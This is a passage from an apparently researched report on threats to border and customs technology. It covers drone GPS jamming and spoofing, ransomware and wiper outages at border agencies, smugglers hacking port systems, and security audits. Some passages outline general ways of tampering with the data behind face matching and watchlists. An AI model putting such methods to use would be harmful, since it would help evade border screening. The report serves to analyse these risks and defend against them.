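An agent at a screen loses the picture whether a camera has waited a year for a part or been hit by a sniper, but the timing differs. Hamas disabled cameras just when its fighters needed them out of action, whereas the US failures built up gradually and staff could plan patrols around them. AI probably had little to do with the US failures in 2024, because the affected equipment was mainly remote video towers, to which CBP has been adding autonomous functions since.

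CBP officials say the older towers have improved since February 2025, but GAO's June 2026 assessment gives no percentage, so we can't tell how many of the 150 cameras are working again. According to the assessment, the existing towers have met their requirements for detection, availability and data transmission, but this programme milestone does not show how many towers work on a given day. Officials also said they would need more operating money than planned to maintain the towers. A larger network with the same repair problems could have more broken cameras than the old one.

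### Jamming and false navigation signals

Operators already know where a fixed tower is, but a drone usually works out its position from satellite signals, which are very weak by the time they reach the ground. A jammer drowns out these signals with radio noise. The receiver then shows that it has no position, so the crew normally knows something is wrong. Spoofing uses imitation signals to make the receiver calculate a false position, and it can go unnoticed for longer because the instruments look normal.

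In either case, the drone's camera and detection model may still work perfectly. If the drone's reported position is false, the model could correctly detect a group of people and the system could still send a patrol to the wrong valley. An alert operator might notice that the landscape in the picture doesn't match the map. Interference can also affect fixed sites, because much of their equipment gets the time from satellites.

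In December 2015 Timothy Bennett, a programme manager in DHS's science branch, said that drug traffickers were spending money on jamming and spoofing, which made it hard for border drones to get reliable coordinates. This was one official's public remark about navigation rather than AI, and he gave no dates or places, so it is weaker evidence than an incident report.

Later evidence from Europe's eastern border shows interference on a larger scale. In October 2024 Finland's coast guard, part of its Border Guard, reported that disruption of satellite navigation in the Baltic Sea had persisted since April. It had also seen tankers falsify their positions to hide visits to Russian ports. This misled anyone tracking the tankers and gave false data to any risk-scoring software that used their reported positions. The wider disruption may have had another purpose, such as protecting Russian sites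 from drones, with ships and border patrols affected because they were nearby.

Border forces face the same side effect when they defend themselves, because a jammer strong enough to stop an attacker's drone may also disrupt their own drones. The system awaiting tests at Gaza was meant to take control of the hostile drone and steer it away rather than simply jam it.

### Strikes on data centres

An agency that moves its AI to a distant data centre also moves part of the physical risk there. In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon's cloud business reported that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that a strike near another site, in Bahrain, had damaged equipment. The company said the strikes caused structural damage, disrupted power and led to water damage from firefighting.

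The effect of these attacks on governments is less clear. Amazon's notices covered its own cloud services and did not identify the customers using them, so they do not show whether any government service stopped, let alone a border system that used AI.

Unlike the loss of a tower, the loss of a data centre could stop face matching at every crossing without a local copy of the photographs, even while the cameras and gates still had power. Staff would notice within minutes and switch to manual checks, but they might at first mistake the attack for an ordinary network fault. Cloud companies guard against the loss of one building by keeping copies in others nearby, but strikes on two buildings in the same area weaken that protection. A copy in another country would be safer from the same attack, although an agency may have legal or political reasons not to keep travellers' fingerprints abroad.

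## What have cyber-attacks that shut systems down done to borders and customs?

Since 2020, cyber-attacks have interrupted border or customs systems in Argentina, Costa Rica, Albania and Lithuania, and probably at one crossing in Ukraine. The public accounts contain no mention of AI in any of the affected systems. But the attacks mostly cut off access to records of travellers and goods, which face matching and risk scoring also need.

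### How an attack makes a system unavailable

Ransomware encrypts files so that nobody can read them without a secret key, which the attacker offers to sell. Programs that need those files stop working. An organisation with good backups can often refuse to pay, so many gangs also steal a copy of the data and threaten to publish it. Allan Liska, an analyst quoted in SecurityWeek's *Cyberattack Causes Chaos in Costa Rica Government Systems*, calls this double extortion and considers the threat to publish harder to deal with than the encryption.

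A wiper destroys data, so victims cannot buy a key to recover it. *HermeticWiper malware attack (2022)*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre on cyber defence, explains how one wiper worked in Ukraine. It overwrote files, disabled the backup copies that Windows makes, and damaged the part of the disk that a computer reads first when it starts. It then forced a restart, and the computer failed to start. The attackers released ransomware at the same time, apparently as a decoy, so a technician who saw the ransom note might have thought the files were recoverable.

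In a distributed denial-of-service attack, the attacker uses many computers to send a server more requests than it can answer, so genuine users can't get through. The attack leaves the data alone, and service usually returns once the traffic stops or the network operator filters it out. A public website where importers file declarations is more exposed to this than a scanner on a private network. CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, analysed 806 cyber-attacks linked to Russia's war on Ukraine and lists denial-of-service attacks as one of the main types. But none of the border and customs outages described below was reported as one.

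Defenders often widen an outage by disconnecting systems that still work. Ransomware and wipers can spread across a network, and in the first hours nobody knows how far they have gone. Technicians who leave a healthy database connected may lose it and its backups, while disconnecting it interrupts the service but gives them time to check each machine. An attacker can therefore stop a border system without reaching it. The length of the outage then depends partly on how soon technicians can be confident that the system is clean.

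### Argentina closes its borders for four hours

Argentina's national migration agency shut down SICaM, the system that records people entering and leaving the country, at 8 a.m. on 27 August 2020 after an attack by a ransomware group called Netwalker. Staff at border posts had begun to notice computer problems at about 5:45 a.m. The agency's head office found out at around 7, when many checkpoints called for technical help, according to a criminal complaint described by The Jerusalem Post.

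Jetter (2020) reports in *Proyecto de Declaración*, a draft declaration for Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, that the borders then stayed closed for about four hours. The pandemic had already left only five land crossings, one airport and one ferry terminal open, so the closure affected far fewer people than it would have in a normal year. Jetter explains that the borders must close when SICaM is down because officers cannot check travellers against court orders and Interpol records.

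The malware had encrypted files on individual computers and some on a file server. The agency's technical examination found that the main database had not suffered a severe attack and that its files were unmodified. But the criminal complaint, quoted in *Proyecto de Resolución* (Banfi, Martínez and colleagues, 2020), alleged that intruders had altered information. The alleged alteration may have been the encryption itself. According to the complaint, authorised users also could not process the data at any time that day, so the crossings probably reopened before their usual records came back. When Jetter wrote, staff were still resetting the affected computers by hand, and the border posts were using a provisional system.

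The attackers encrypted some files and copied others. The agency understated this in public, saying it had contained an "attempted" cyber-attack that had caused services to fail, according to El Cronista. The attackers raised their ransom demand from about $2 million to about $4 million, the government refused to pay, and travellers' personal data later appeared online.

Investigators had not yet established whether the attack started at the edge of the network or inside the head office. Both parliamentary documents criticise the government's handling of cybersecurity, but their account of the outage comes largely from the findings and complaint of the migration agency, the Dirección Nacional de Migraciones. Neither document mentions AI. The agency has a protocol for failures of its automated gates, but nothing in these accounts indicates that the attack affected any of the gates.

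### Albania switches off its border records

On the evening of Friday 9 September 2022, Albania's Interior Ministry found attackers inside a police computer system. The ministry temporarily shut down all its systems, including the Total Information Management System (TIMS), according to *Albania reports 2nd cyberattack by Iran, on border systems* (Semini, Associated Press, 2022). TIMS records entries and exits. It also helps automate passport checks and compares travellers with lists of fugitives, according to *Albanian PM says Iranian hackers hit country with another cyberattack* (Janofsky).

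The shutdown covered seaports, airports and border posts. *Albania was hit by a new cyberattack and blames Iran* (Paganini, 2022) quotes a ministry statement that the shutdown was meant "to neutralize the criminal act and secure the systems". So, as in Argentina, the immediate cause of the queues was the defenders' decision to shut systems down.

Reports differ on how many crossings were affected. Semini cites local media reports of long queues at two or more southern crossings. Cimpanu (2022), in *Albania-Iran cyber drama far from over*, cites the interior minister's tweets and names six, including the airport near Tirana, that had stoppages and delays for at least two days. Tirana Times' *Albania says it has repelled renewed Iranian cyber attack* (2022) says that all entry and exit points had delays and that officials at some of them registered travellers by hand. These reports could all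 be true if most delays were short. The prime minister said the border systems were running again on Sunday morning, which would make the outage closer to a day and a half than two days.

Albania also made a different choice from Argentina and kept people moving with handwritten registers. But officers couldn't use those registers to check names against a list of fugitives. It isn't clear from the reports whether they could check names another way, such as by telephoning a colleague with access to the list.

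Albania and the United States blamed Iran, which denied involvement. Days before the attack, Albania had cut diplomatic ties with Iran over a larger attack in July that disabled many government websites and services. CISA's *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania*, published jointly with the FBI, found that the July attackers had first entered the victim's network about 14 months earlier and had returned periodically to copy email.

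According to CCDCOE's *Homeland Justice operations against Albania (2022)*, the attackers got in through a known flaw in an internet-facing Microsoft SharePoint server, which organisations use to share documents. HSToday's summary of the US findings reports that they explored government networks and collected login details in May and June 2022. In July they launched ransomware, then deployed a wiper when defenders began to respond.

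The 14-month figure is for the intrusion behind the July attack and doesn't show how long the attackers were inside TIMS. The US agencies found that the September attackers used similar methods and malware, but the published summaries don't include how they reached the border system. They may have kept some access after July, even though Microsoft and the FBI had been helping with the response, or found another way in. A long intrusion also makes recovery harder, because backups taken during it may contain the intruder's tools.

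### Costa Rica's customs platform is down for 67 days

Costa Rica lost its customs platform for far longer. Early on 18 April 2022, Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, encrypted files at the Ministry of Finance, whose systems include those for customs. Jorge Mora, a former official who helped lead the response, said the gang had spent the previous week probing the ministry's systems. *Conti’s Attack Against Costa Rica Sparks a New Ransomware Era*, a WIRED article reprinted by Q Costa Rica, describes the attack.

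The attack took down TICA, the platform companies in Costa Rica use for customs procedures. EY's *Costa Rica reopens Customs Information System* (2022) says it returned on 24 June, 67 days later. It is unclear how much of the outage was due to the malware and how much to officials' caution. CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)* says the attack on the ministry's servers disabled TICA. Slides about the incident published by the Council of Europe instead link the loss of customs services to leaked information, which suggests that officials may have kept some services off to protect data.

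The head of a security company that worked on the response estimated that the attack affected more than 800 servers. The credit-rating agency Moody's reports in *Government of Costa Rica* (2022) that the ministry cleaned over 3,000 computers and reset its backups to make sure no ransomware remained. A new tax-payment portal opened on 13 June, before customs recovered. Adalid Medrano, a lawyer quoted in Q Costa Rica's *TICA platform remains down two months after Conti cyberattack*, criticised the ministry for having no plan to keep its services going.

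Trade slowed but did not stop. Early in the outage, the director of the exporters' chamber said that some border crossings had delays because officers were processing shipments manually, and asked for longer opening hours. Perishable goods were waiting in cold storage. The law firm BLP told its clients that the customs directorate had issued temporary rules for moving goods from ports to warehouses and for clearing imports and exports. A manual import form became available after about ten days, but it involved a lot of paperwork and took days to process. The government gave priority to exports, so non-perishable imports sat in the ports for 20 to 25 days, according to Moody's.

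The cost is much less certain. Moody's cites local media reports of losses of about $38 million a day. But according to SecurityWeek, the director of the exporters' chamber gave $38 million as the value of Costa Rica's normal daily exports, so someone may have mistaken the value of all exports for the amount lost. An exporters' union put the losses on a single Wednesday at $200 million, according to The Record's *Conti ransomware attack was aimed at destabilizing government transition* (2022). *Alleged Cyberattack on Costa Rican Treasury and Customs Systems* (2022), a notice from the freight company Expeditors, reports the union's estimate of more than $500 million for one week.

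The union's figure of $200 million is over five times a normal day's exports. It may include imports, or the full value of shipments that arrived late, but a late shipment isn't necessarily a lost sale. Moody's, which had less reason to exaggerate, expected the overall economic cost to be relatively small and kept its growth forecast for the year at 4 percent. The government also had money at stake, since customs charges had provided 19 percent of its revenue in 2021. It told taxpayers to pay through their banks in the meantime.

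None of these accounts specifies whether Costa Rican customs used AI to choose shipments for inspection. If it did, the model would have received little data for two months, because software can't score a paper declaration until somebody types it in. Such data gaps can outlast the attack. When TICA reopened, the customs directorate had to issue mandatory rules for submitting declarations as companies moved off the temporary system.

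### The reported wiper at a Ukrainian border post

The evidence for an attack on Ukrainian border control is weaker. Just after Russia's invasion in February 2022, VentureBeat interviewed Chris Kubecka, a security consultant who had left Ukraine on a bus through the crossing with Romania at Siret. Ukrainian border agents told her that a wiper had struck and that they could only work with pencil and paper. They thought it was the same wiper that had hit some ministries. The Romanian side was apparently unaffected.

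Kubecka had helped the oil company Saudi Aramco recover from a large cyber-attack in 2012, so she was well placed to understand what the agents told her. But she had not yet obtained a sample of the malware. VentureBeat asked Ukraine's border guard and security services about the incident but published no reply from either.

The Washington Post reported the attack first, and two later records repeat the report without adding independent confirmation. CCDCOE cites the two news outlets, and CyberPeace Institute's *Cyberattack on Border Control Station* (2022) uses almost the same words as VentureBeat. Both records date the attack to 25 February, but Kubecka placed it early the next morning.

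It is still plausible that a wiper hit computers at the crossing. HermeticWiper disabled roughly 300 systems at more than a dozen Ukrainian organisations, according to Microsoft figures quoted by CCDCOE. But more than 368,000 people fled the country within days, so there would have been queues even with every computer working. Officers also had to check travellers closely, because men aged 18 to 60 were not allowed to leave. Kubecka waited about 28 hours, but nobody has established how much of that was due to the wiper rather than the crowd.

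### One supplier, several airports

The attackers in the cases above each targeted a government, but in September 2025 attackers disrupted airports in several countries through a shared supplier, Collins Aerospace. It makes MUSE, software that airlines use for check-in and baggage drop. The disruption began on Friday 19 September, and by Saturday Brussels, Berlin and London Heathrow were reporting problems, according to TRT World. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, confirmed on Monday that the cause was ransomware, as reported in Reporter.gr's *Κυβερνοεπίθεση πίσω από το blackout στα αεροδρόμια της Ευρώπης*, which carries a Reuters report.

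The attack hit check-in and baggage systems, not passport control. Collins said it affected only electronic check-in and baggage drop, and that staff could work around it manually. Describing the incident as an attack on borders is therefore wrong, although long check-in queues do change when passengers reach the passport desks.

The disruption had a single cause, but its severity varied widely between airports. Brussels Airport cancelled at least 10 flights on the first day and 60 of about 550 on Monday, while staff checked passengers in on iPads and laptops. Berlin's check-in system was still down on Monday, when the marathon had brought extra passengers to the city. Some passengers there had handwritten boarding passes, and departures ran more than an hour late. Dublin reported minimal impact, and easyJet said its operations were unaffected. The reports do not explain these differences,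 but they probably depended partly on how many airlines used MUSE at each airport and how well the manual substitute worked.

A similar attack could disrupt a border check that relies on airlines' equipment, as CBP's face matching does. If the airlines' cameras ran on a supplier's boarding software, losing that software could stop the face matching even if CBP's own systems and photographs were intact.

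### Attacks in 2026

Lithuania's customs agency detected an attack on 10 November 2026. Antoniuk (2026), in *Lithuanian customs agency restores services after cyberattack, possible data breach*, reports that the agency temporarily shut down BAP, the portal that people and businesses use to log in to customs services and some European Commission systems. The shutdown cut Lithuanian users off from EU platforms for processing import declarations and checking the customs status of goods, though there is no indication that the EU platforms themselves had failed.

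The agency restored part of the service by 16 November, but users still couldn't log in with digital certificates. It confirmed that someone had gained unauthorised access to BAP, and personal data may have leaked. Its head, Vygantas Paigozinas, said preliminary findings suggested that the attackers had tried to reach government systems with more sensitive information and could have damaged the agency's equipment. If so, closing the portal may have prevented a longer outage.

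On the same day, customs systems in Cyprus also went down, and the head of the customs agents' association complained about goods stuck at the port of Limassol. The customs department called it a technical problem, according to Politis' *Τεχνικό μπλακάουτ στα Τελωνεία* (2026), though from the outside it looked much like an attack. The department said that backup procedures had kept goods moving and denied that perishable goods had been held up.

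A cyber-attack on a port can also delay customs work, even when no customs agency is attacked, because working scanners at the port entrance may have no trucks to scan. On 4 August 2026, a cyber-attack caused an outage across the systems of the authority that runs North Carolina's ports. The Maritime Executive's *Cyberattack Slows Operations at North Carolina’s Three Ports* reports that the authority opened its truck gates at 8 a.m. the next day and warned drivers to expect delays. Chatzis and Stavrou list an example from May 2020, when an attack attributed to Israeli hackers disrupted computers at a major Iranian port and caused traffic jams.

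### The incidents compared

The table below covers the five government cases and Collins Aerospace. It can't show how often such attacks happen, because agencies disclose few of them. Chatzis and Stavrou suspected that secrecy was one reason their own list was so short. The table probably overstates how often attackers succeed in causing disruption, because an attack that defenders stop within minutes is easier to keep secret than one that leaves travellers queuing. It also leaves out accidental outages, so it can't show whether attacks or ordinary faults caused more delay at borders.

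"None reported" in the last column means only that the public accounts do not mention AI, not that the systems had none.

| Date | Target | Entry route | Duration | Effect on the border | AI involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Argentina's migration agency | Not established in the early investigation | Borders closed for about 4 hours; data unavailable all day | No crossings at the posts still open during the pandemic | None reported |
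| February 2022 | Ukrainian border post near Siret (reported by a witness, not officially confirmed) | Unknown | Unknown | Officers used pencil and paper; refugees waited longer | None reported |
| April 2022 | Costa Rica's customs platform | Unconfirmed | 67 days | Manual clearance; some imports waited 20 to 25 days | None reported |
| September 2022 | Albania's border records system | Unknown; the related July attack began with a flaw in an internet-facing server | About 2 days | Queues and some handwritten records | None reported |
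| September 2025 | Collins Aerospace's check-in software | Unconfirmed | At least 3 days at some airports | None on passport control; flights delayed or cancelled | None reported |
| November 2026 | Lithuania's customs portal | Not disclosed by 16 November | 6 days until partial restoration | Users lost access to import and goods-status systems | None reported |

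## What can an intruder do without stopping the system?

Staff will notice an outage, even if they mistake its cause, so an intruder who wants information, or wants one container to leave a port unnoticed, has good reason to keep everything running. Such an intruder can copy records, change them or learn how officers choose what to inspect. All three are possible where no AI is in use, but each can do more harm when an AI system uses the same data.

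### Copying, changing and learning

An intruder can copy face images and leave the originals in place, so nobody notices anything missing. Travellers can't change their faces as they would a stolen password. A picture of an unnamed driver once identified the driver only to people who knew them, but face-matching software can now search for the same face in collections that include names. The photograph alone won't get a thief through a border gate, because the thief still has to stand in front of the camera.

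An intruder who changes a stored record can make a working model accept the wrong person with a high score. If a border database holds a photograph for each passport number, an intruder could replace one traveller's photograph with an impostor's. When the impostor arrives, the model gives a high score because it measures only how closely the two pictures match, not whether the stored photograph belongs to the person named in the record. An officer could catch the swap by checking a copy that the intruder had not reached, such as the photograph on an old visa application.

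An even simpler attack is to delete someone from a watchlist. When that person travels, the software compares them with everyone left on the list and correctly reports no match. An injection attack could produce the same result by sending false data straight to the model, but it would leave the stored list intact for investigators to check.

If smugglers learn that a risk-scoring system gives low scores to companies with clean records, they can hide drugs in those companies' containers. Knowing the system's criteria is more useful when it applies them consistently. Random inspections limit this advantage because smugglers cannot use stolen data to predict them.

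### The photographs that Perceptics took

The clearest example of copying involved images that CBP had collected to test AI. In 2018 the agency began a pilot at the Anzalduas crossing in Texas to find out whether cameras could photograph people in moving cars well enough for face matching. CBP hired the technology company Unisys, which subcontracted the camera installation to Perceptics, already a supplier of number-plate readers. The main account of what followed is *Review of CBP’s Major Cybersecurity Incident during a 2019 Biometric Pilot* (2020), by the DHS Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog.

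Perceptics asked at least three times between August 2018 and January 2019 to service its equipment. CBP and Unisys approved the routine work, such as replacing camera lenses. During the visits, Perceptics staff also copied travellers' photographs from the computer connected to the cameras onto an unencrypted portable drive. The drive went back to the company's office in Tennessee, where staff put the images on a Perceptics server. A Unisys investigation found that the company wanted the images to improve performance. CBP had not authorised the copying and did not know about it.

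Before 13 May 2019, an outside attacker attacked the Perceptics network with ransomware and demanded 20 bitcoin. Perceptics refused to pay, and the attacker published more than 9,000 files on the dark web. The attacker obtained CBP's images from Perceptics without entering CBP's own network.

According to the review, Perceptics admitted to downloading about 184,000 images, which CBP reduced to about 100,000 after removing duplicates. CBP found 19 of them on the dark web, but the attacker may have stolen many more without publishing them. The company's network also held 105,000 number-plate images from earlier work, and CNN (2020) reported that at least 50,000 American plate numbers had appeared on the dark web. CBP had allowed Perceptics to keep the plate images for a year, but the company kept them longer. The attacker also took diagrams and configuration details for CBP's plate-reader programmes,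 which could help someone plan a later attack.

The pilot's computer at the crossing had an open USB port and held unencrypted images, even though Perceptics employees had completed their privacy and security training, the contracts included the required clauses, and CBP had produced 56 privacy documents while developing its wider face-matching programme. CBP later disabled the USB connections and added encryption. Disabling the connections was probably the more relevant fix, since encryption doesn't necessarily stop a technician from copying files from an unlocked computer. Keeping no photographs on the equipment is safer still, and CBP's detailed checks at three other sites found no stored traveller images.

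The contract required companies to report a suspected incident within an hour. Perceptics told Unisys, but Unisys did not immediately tell CBP, which learned of the breach from a news article about a week later.

CBP accepted the watchdog's three recommendations but rejected its conclusion that the agency had failed to protect the data adequately. Nextgov's *DHS watchdog weighs in on 2019 biometrics leak* (2020) quotes an official who blamed "a subcontractor who disregarded the terms of their contract". A year earlier, the head of Perceptics had written in HSToday that the company acted within its contracts. The auditors interviewed neither Perceptics nor Unisys, so the review relies on CBP's records and Unisys's account. Still, Perceptics breaking the rules doesn't excuse the open port, and the watchdog held CBP ultimately responsible for securing the equipment.

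The harm to travellers is hard to judge. DHS declared a major incident, mainly because of the damage to its reputation and public confidence, while CBP's privacy office rated the risk to individuals as low. The images were not linked to names or other personal details, which makes them less useful to a thief today. They could become more useful as face-searching tools improve, because people's faces change little for years.

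### Smugglers in the ports' computers

Criminals who hack ports often want a particular container. A driver who collects one normally has to give a reference number, or PIN code, that the shipping company issues once someone has paid for the transport. Anyone with the code can pose as the driver, drive the container away and unload the drugs hidden in it. According to OCCRP, authorities in Rotterdam began to notice more stolen and misdirected containers in 2018, and Europol, the EU's police agency, named the method PIN code fraud.

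Criminals can get the code without hacking. As many as 10,000 people in a single shipping company may be able to see it, and an internal Europol report obtained by OCCRP found that criminals had paid between 20,000 and 300,000 euros for one code. Rotterdam's seaport police chief said that corrupting employees was the most common way criminals gained access. European police believe the fraud has helped move at least 200 tonnes of cocaine through Rotterdam and Antwerp since 2018. The figure is necessarily a rough estimate, because some drivers remove the drugs and then deliver the container to its rightful owner, who may never learn of the fraud.

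Encrypted messages show that the Dutch hacker who looked up companies' scanning histories offered traffickers this fraud as part of a 500,000-euro package. He would recommend a company whose containers were rarely scanned, then cancel the genuine collection and forge a transport order so that the traffickers' driver could take the container. The companies apparently did not know about the scheme.

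Customs officers inspected only about 2 percent of the containers passing through Europe's main ports in 2021, so a smuggler who chose one at random would usually have succeeded. But officers don't choose containers at random, and they are presumably much more likely to inspect one from a known cocaine route, so the hacker's information would have been most valuable on such routes.

The hacker's advice did not protect every shipment. In February 2020, police in Costa Rica found 3.8 tonnes of cocaine in a container of ornamental plants because the container's weight did not match its declared weight. The Dutch court that convicted the hacker in 2022 found that he had recommended the plant company to the traffickers, but the weight check did not depend on the company's scanning history.

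Port Technology's *Dutch court jails hacker over port cocaine smuggling* reports that Dutch authorities intercepted a second shipment in September 2020, about 210 kilograms of cocaine hidden among wine bottles. Days later, the hacker gained access to a container terminal in Antwerp through an office clerk who had agreed to install malware on a work computer for 10,000 euros. The authorities had seized the wine shipment before this break-in, although some news reports link the two. The 2022 court noted no evidence that the hacker took part in trafficking after the break-in.

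*Dutch court convicts hacker who exploited port networks for drug trafficking* (Paganini, 2026) quotes an appeal ruling that found no sign that the attackers had taken over an administrator's account, although the hacker had boasted to his associates that he was close to total control of the terminal's network. With an ordinary employee's access, the group opened the container-management program many times and obtained staff photographs, building layouts and the positions of cameras. Their access lasted from September 2020 until at least April 2021, and the terminal kept working throughout.

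In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld his hacking conviction and found him guilty of forging transport documents and port records. It also convicted him over the 210 kilograms of cocaine, but cut his sentence from ten years to seven because the appeal had taken too long. SC Media reports that one drug-import charge was dropped, apparently the one over the Costa Rican shipment, so the 2022 findings about that shipment may no longer stand. He has appealed again.

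These were proven intrusions, but the accounts do not mention AI in the port systems or in the choice of containers to scan.

### Weaknesses in the Schengen Information System

Audits can find weaknesses that have existed for years without anyone exploiting them. The Schengen Information System lets European border authorities share records of suspected criminals and people staying in Europe illegally. Bloomberg's *EU Border Software Vulnerable to Hacks, Confidential Reports Warn* (July 2025) reported that an audit had found thousands of security problems of "high" severity in the system. The auditor was the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

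Too many accounts also had administrator-level access to the database, which the auditor called an avoidable weakness that insiders could exploit. An administrator can often change records as well as read them. More such accounts give an intruder more passwords to steal, and may make it harder for investigators to identify which one was misused.

The number of flaws can overstate the risk. Security scans can count the same missing update once for every computer that lacks it, and a "high" rating does not show that an outsider could reach the flaw. The time taken to fix the flaws is more worrying. Biometric Update's *Sopra Steria under fire for EU border biometric system vulnerabilities* reports that Sopra Steria, which developed and maintains the system, took between eight months and five and a half years to fix them. Agence Europe's *Schengen Information System* adds that eu-LISA, which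 oversees the work, faced criticism for failing to inform its management board.

The European Commission replied that there was no evidence that anyone had obtained or stolen data from the system, and that it had not been notified of a breach, according to Agence Europe's *Security flaws in Schengen Information System* (2025). Bloomberg also reported no evidence of theft. This is only partly reassuring, since a careful intruder may leave little evidence, but it would be wrong to describe the audit as a hack.

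eu-LISA's *Data Protection Office Annual Work Report 2025* (2026) describes an inspection in December 2023 and a final report in September 2024, which is probably the one Bloomberg saw. That inspection report made 22 recommendations, with deadlines of three to twelve months. By December 2025, after all the original deadlines had passed, the supervisor had confirmed that 14 were closed and had extended the deadline for some of the rest. These figures do not show how many of the thousands of flaws remain, because one recommendation may cover many of them.

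Some of the changes are to management rather than software. Since September 2025, a committee of eu-LISA's board has expected quarterly updates on unfinished recommendations. Following an earlier audit recommendation, the agency's data protection officer also joins the meetings held to decide whether new systems are ready, including the one for the Entry/Exit System on 6 October 2025. eu-LISA says several of its large systems already use machine learning, but does not name them in the same passage.

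### CBP's app and its staff accounts

An audit of the CBP One app shows how a weakness outside an AI system can affect the data the system receives. From January 2023, people without visas or similar documents could book an appointment through the app at a crossing on the US southern border. They submitted personal details and a photograph, and the app checked that a live person was in front of the camera.

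Biometric Update's *CBP One app found to have issues vetting users, security vulnerabilities* explains that the photographs joined a collection that CBP's face-matching service used when people arrived. The Automated Targeting System compared the other details with law-enforcement databases and applied rules based on officers' experience and trends in suspicious activity. An intruder who changed data early in this process could therefore have affected both checks.

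The inspector general found vulnerabilities in the mobile app, the web version and the computers supporting them, and warned that attackers could use a weakness in the web version to reach internal systems. The accounts of the audit do not report that anyone did. CBP had not done a formal risk assessment before adding appointments to the app, according to FedScoop's *CBP could have better prepared for tech challenges with app, watchdog says*.

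The auditors also found data that looked unreliable even though nobody had broken in. Of the roughly 265,000 people who registered between January and August 2023, 79 percent gave the same intended US address as someone who did not appear to be related to them. For example, 358 people gave the address of one four-bedroom house. People may share an address for innocent reasons, such as getting help from the same charity, and the auditors singled out only seven addresses, used by 1,696 people, as suspicious. But staff at individual ports of entry had not noticed the pattern at the four-bedroom house, because CBP did not routinely compare data from different crossings. Tighter passwords would not have helped, because the applicants entered the addresses themselves.

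CBP agreed to all three of the audit's recommendations. A spokesperson told The Dallas Express that the agency had made significant improvements since the auditors' fieldwork ended in January 2024, and argued that the app was more secure than having people arrive without advance information. The summary page for DHS OIG's *CBP Did Not Thoroughly Plan CBP One™ Risks and Opportunities Implement Improvements* lists one recommendation as still open, which is for CBP to check its applications routinely for missing updates and unsafe settings.

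A later audit found that all of the more than 76,000 people with access to CBP's network could use a powerful account meant for special tasks, according to FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities*. Any of them could have changed other users' passwords and permissions, or taken over accounts with access to sensitive data. A corrupt employee would have needed little technical skill to do this. Jamison's *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP’s IT Access Control* (2026) reports that the auditors also found more than 100 unauthorised ways to gain administrator-level permissions, and that CBP had not promptly disabled 20 percent of sampled employee accounts.

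The auditors tried to break into the network themselves, which provides stronger evidence of a weakness than a list of missing updates. But their reported findings do not include any break-in by a real attacker. CBP blamed human error and difficulty tracking changes to accounts. It withdrew the excessive permissions, and a further scan found no similar mistake elsewhere. The inspector general closed one recommendation but wanted more evidence that CBP had dealt with the more than 100 routes.

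FEDagent's *OIG Finds Cyber Lapses at TSA, CBP, Agencies Addressing Concerns* describes another audit with better results, covering a single CBP system that the government considers especially valuable. Most of the security and privacy controls the auditors tested were in place, and CBP was fixing flaws in the database effectively.

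## Can suppliers and repair staff compromise the equipment?

The agency that owns a scanner has to give suppliers and repair staff access to it so they can open the cabinet to replace worn parts and log in to install new software. A dishonest technician could use that access to copy images or disable the machine, and so could an intruder who had taken over the technician's laptop.

The fullest public account of this problem is the NIS Cooperation Group's *EU Coordinated Risk Assessment Detection Equipment* (2026). The group brings together EU governments, the European Commission and ENISA. Its assessment covers detection equipment, which is used to find hidden objects, substances or people and includes X-ray scanners, radiation monitors and number-plate readers. Some of these devices use AI, but the group left the risks specific to AI for a possible separate study.

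### From factory to scrapyard

The manufacturer and its component suppliers have the most freedom to tamper with a scanner, because they handle it before the customer sees it. An engineer at the factory could add a secret account to the software, or a part that sends copies of images elsewhere. Security specialists call any hidden way into a system a backdoor, which is different from a backdoor in a poisoned model. Customs officers can test whether a new scanner shows a pistol in a crate, but the test won't reveal a secret account that nobody has used yet. One EU member state reported that it struggled to guard against backdoors because the equipment worked as a "black box".

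Installers connect the scanner to its power supply and, if the agency wants it, to a network. They learn the layout of the site and may set the first passwords. An installer could add a modem that gives an outsider a private connection to the machine, and the NIS Cooperation Group warns that satellite links are especially hard to monitor. Carelessness, such as leaving the factory password unchanged, can do similar damage.

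The manufacturer supplies a scanner's software updates and usually has exclusive control of the software, so the agency must either trust each update or go without. A corrupted update could alter or disable every scanner of the same model, whereas a technician tampering by hand can damage only one at a time. A late update can also be harmful, because a scanner that needs one may stay out of service until it arrives. Adding another company's security software doesn't always help. In one member state, an antivirus program caused serious disruptions and made the equipment temporarily unavailable.

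Technicians carry out maintenance in person or remotely. A visiting technician may plug in a USB stick, which can carry malware even to stand-alone equipment. The national experts behind the assessment considered this realistic. Service staff from Perceptics have already copied travellers' photographs at a border, during visits that CBP had approved.

The manufacturer's staff can maintain scanners remotely, logging in from their own offices to diagnose faults and change settings. This is quicker than sending someone to a distant border post. Depending on the permissions the agency has set, the staff could also copy stored scans or shut the machine down. An intruder who stole the manufacturer's login details might be able to reach scanners in several countries.

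A scanner can stay in use after the contract it came with has ended. In July 2026 Belgium approved replacing the scanning tunnels at Antwerp and Zeebrugge after about 20 years of use, according to the Belgian Council of Ministers' *Overheidsopdracht voor de Algemene Administratie van de Douane en Accijnzen* (2026). The new contract includes ten years of maintenance.

When an agency disposes of an old scanner, whoever collects it also gets any storage drives left inside. These could hold images, passwords and network settings, and the settings might help someone attack scanners still in use. The agency can prevent this by erasing or destroying the drives first. None of the 13 risk scenarios in the EU assessment covers disposal.

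### Who supervises the technicians?

Almost all EU customs administrations use remote maintenance. The NIS Cooperation Group found that many let suppliers connect unsupervised, and that only a few have their own officials watch when someone accesses the equipment. At least one member state keeps no access records. Some experts reported that not everyone with access had a security clearance.

Missing records matter most after something has gone wrong. If a scanner's settings have changed, an agency without records can't tell whether a technician changed them, or even who was connected that day. An official watching the session would give some protection, but would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a suspicious command.

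No customs administration in the 27 member states can repair and maintain its own equipment. If an agency stopped trusting its supplier and cut off the supplier's access, its scanners would gradually break down. This is partly why the experts ranked dependence on a few manufacturers as the most serious risk.

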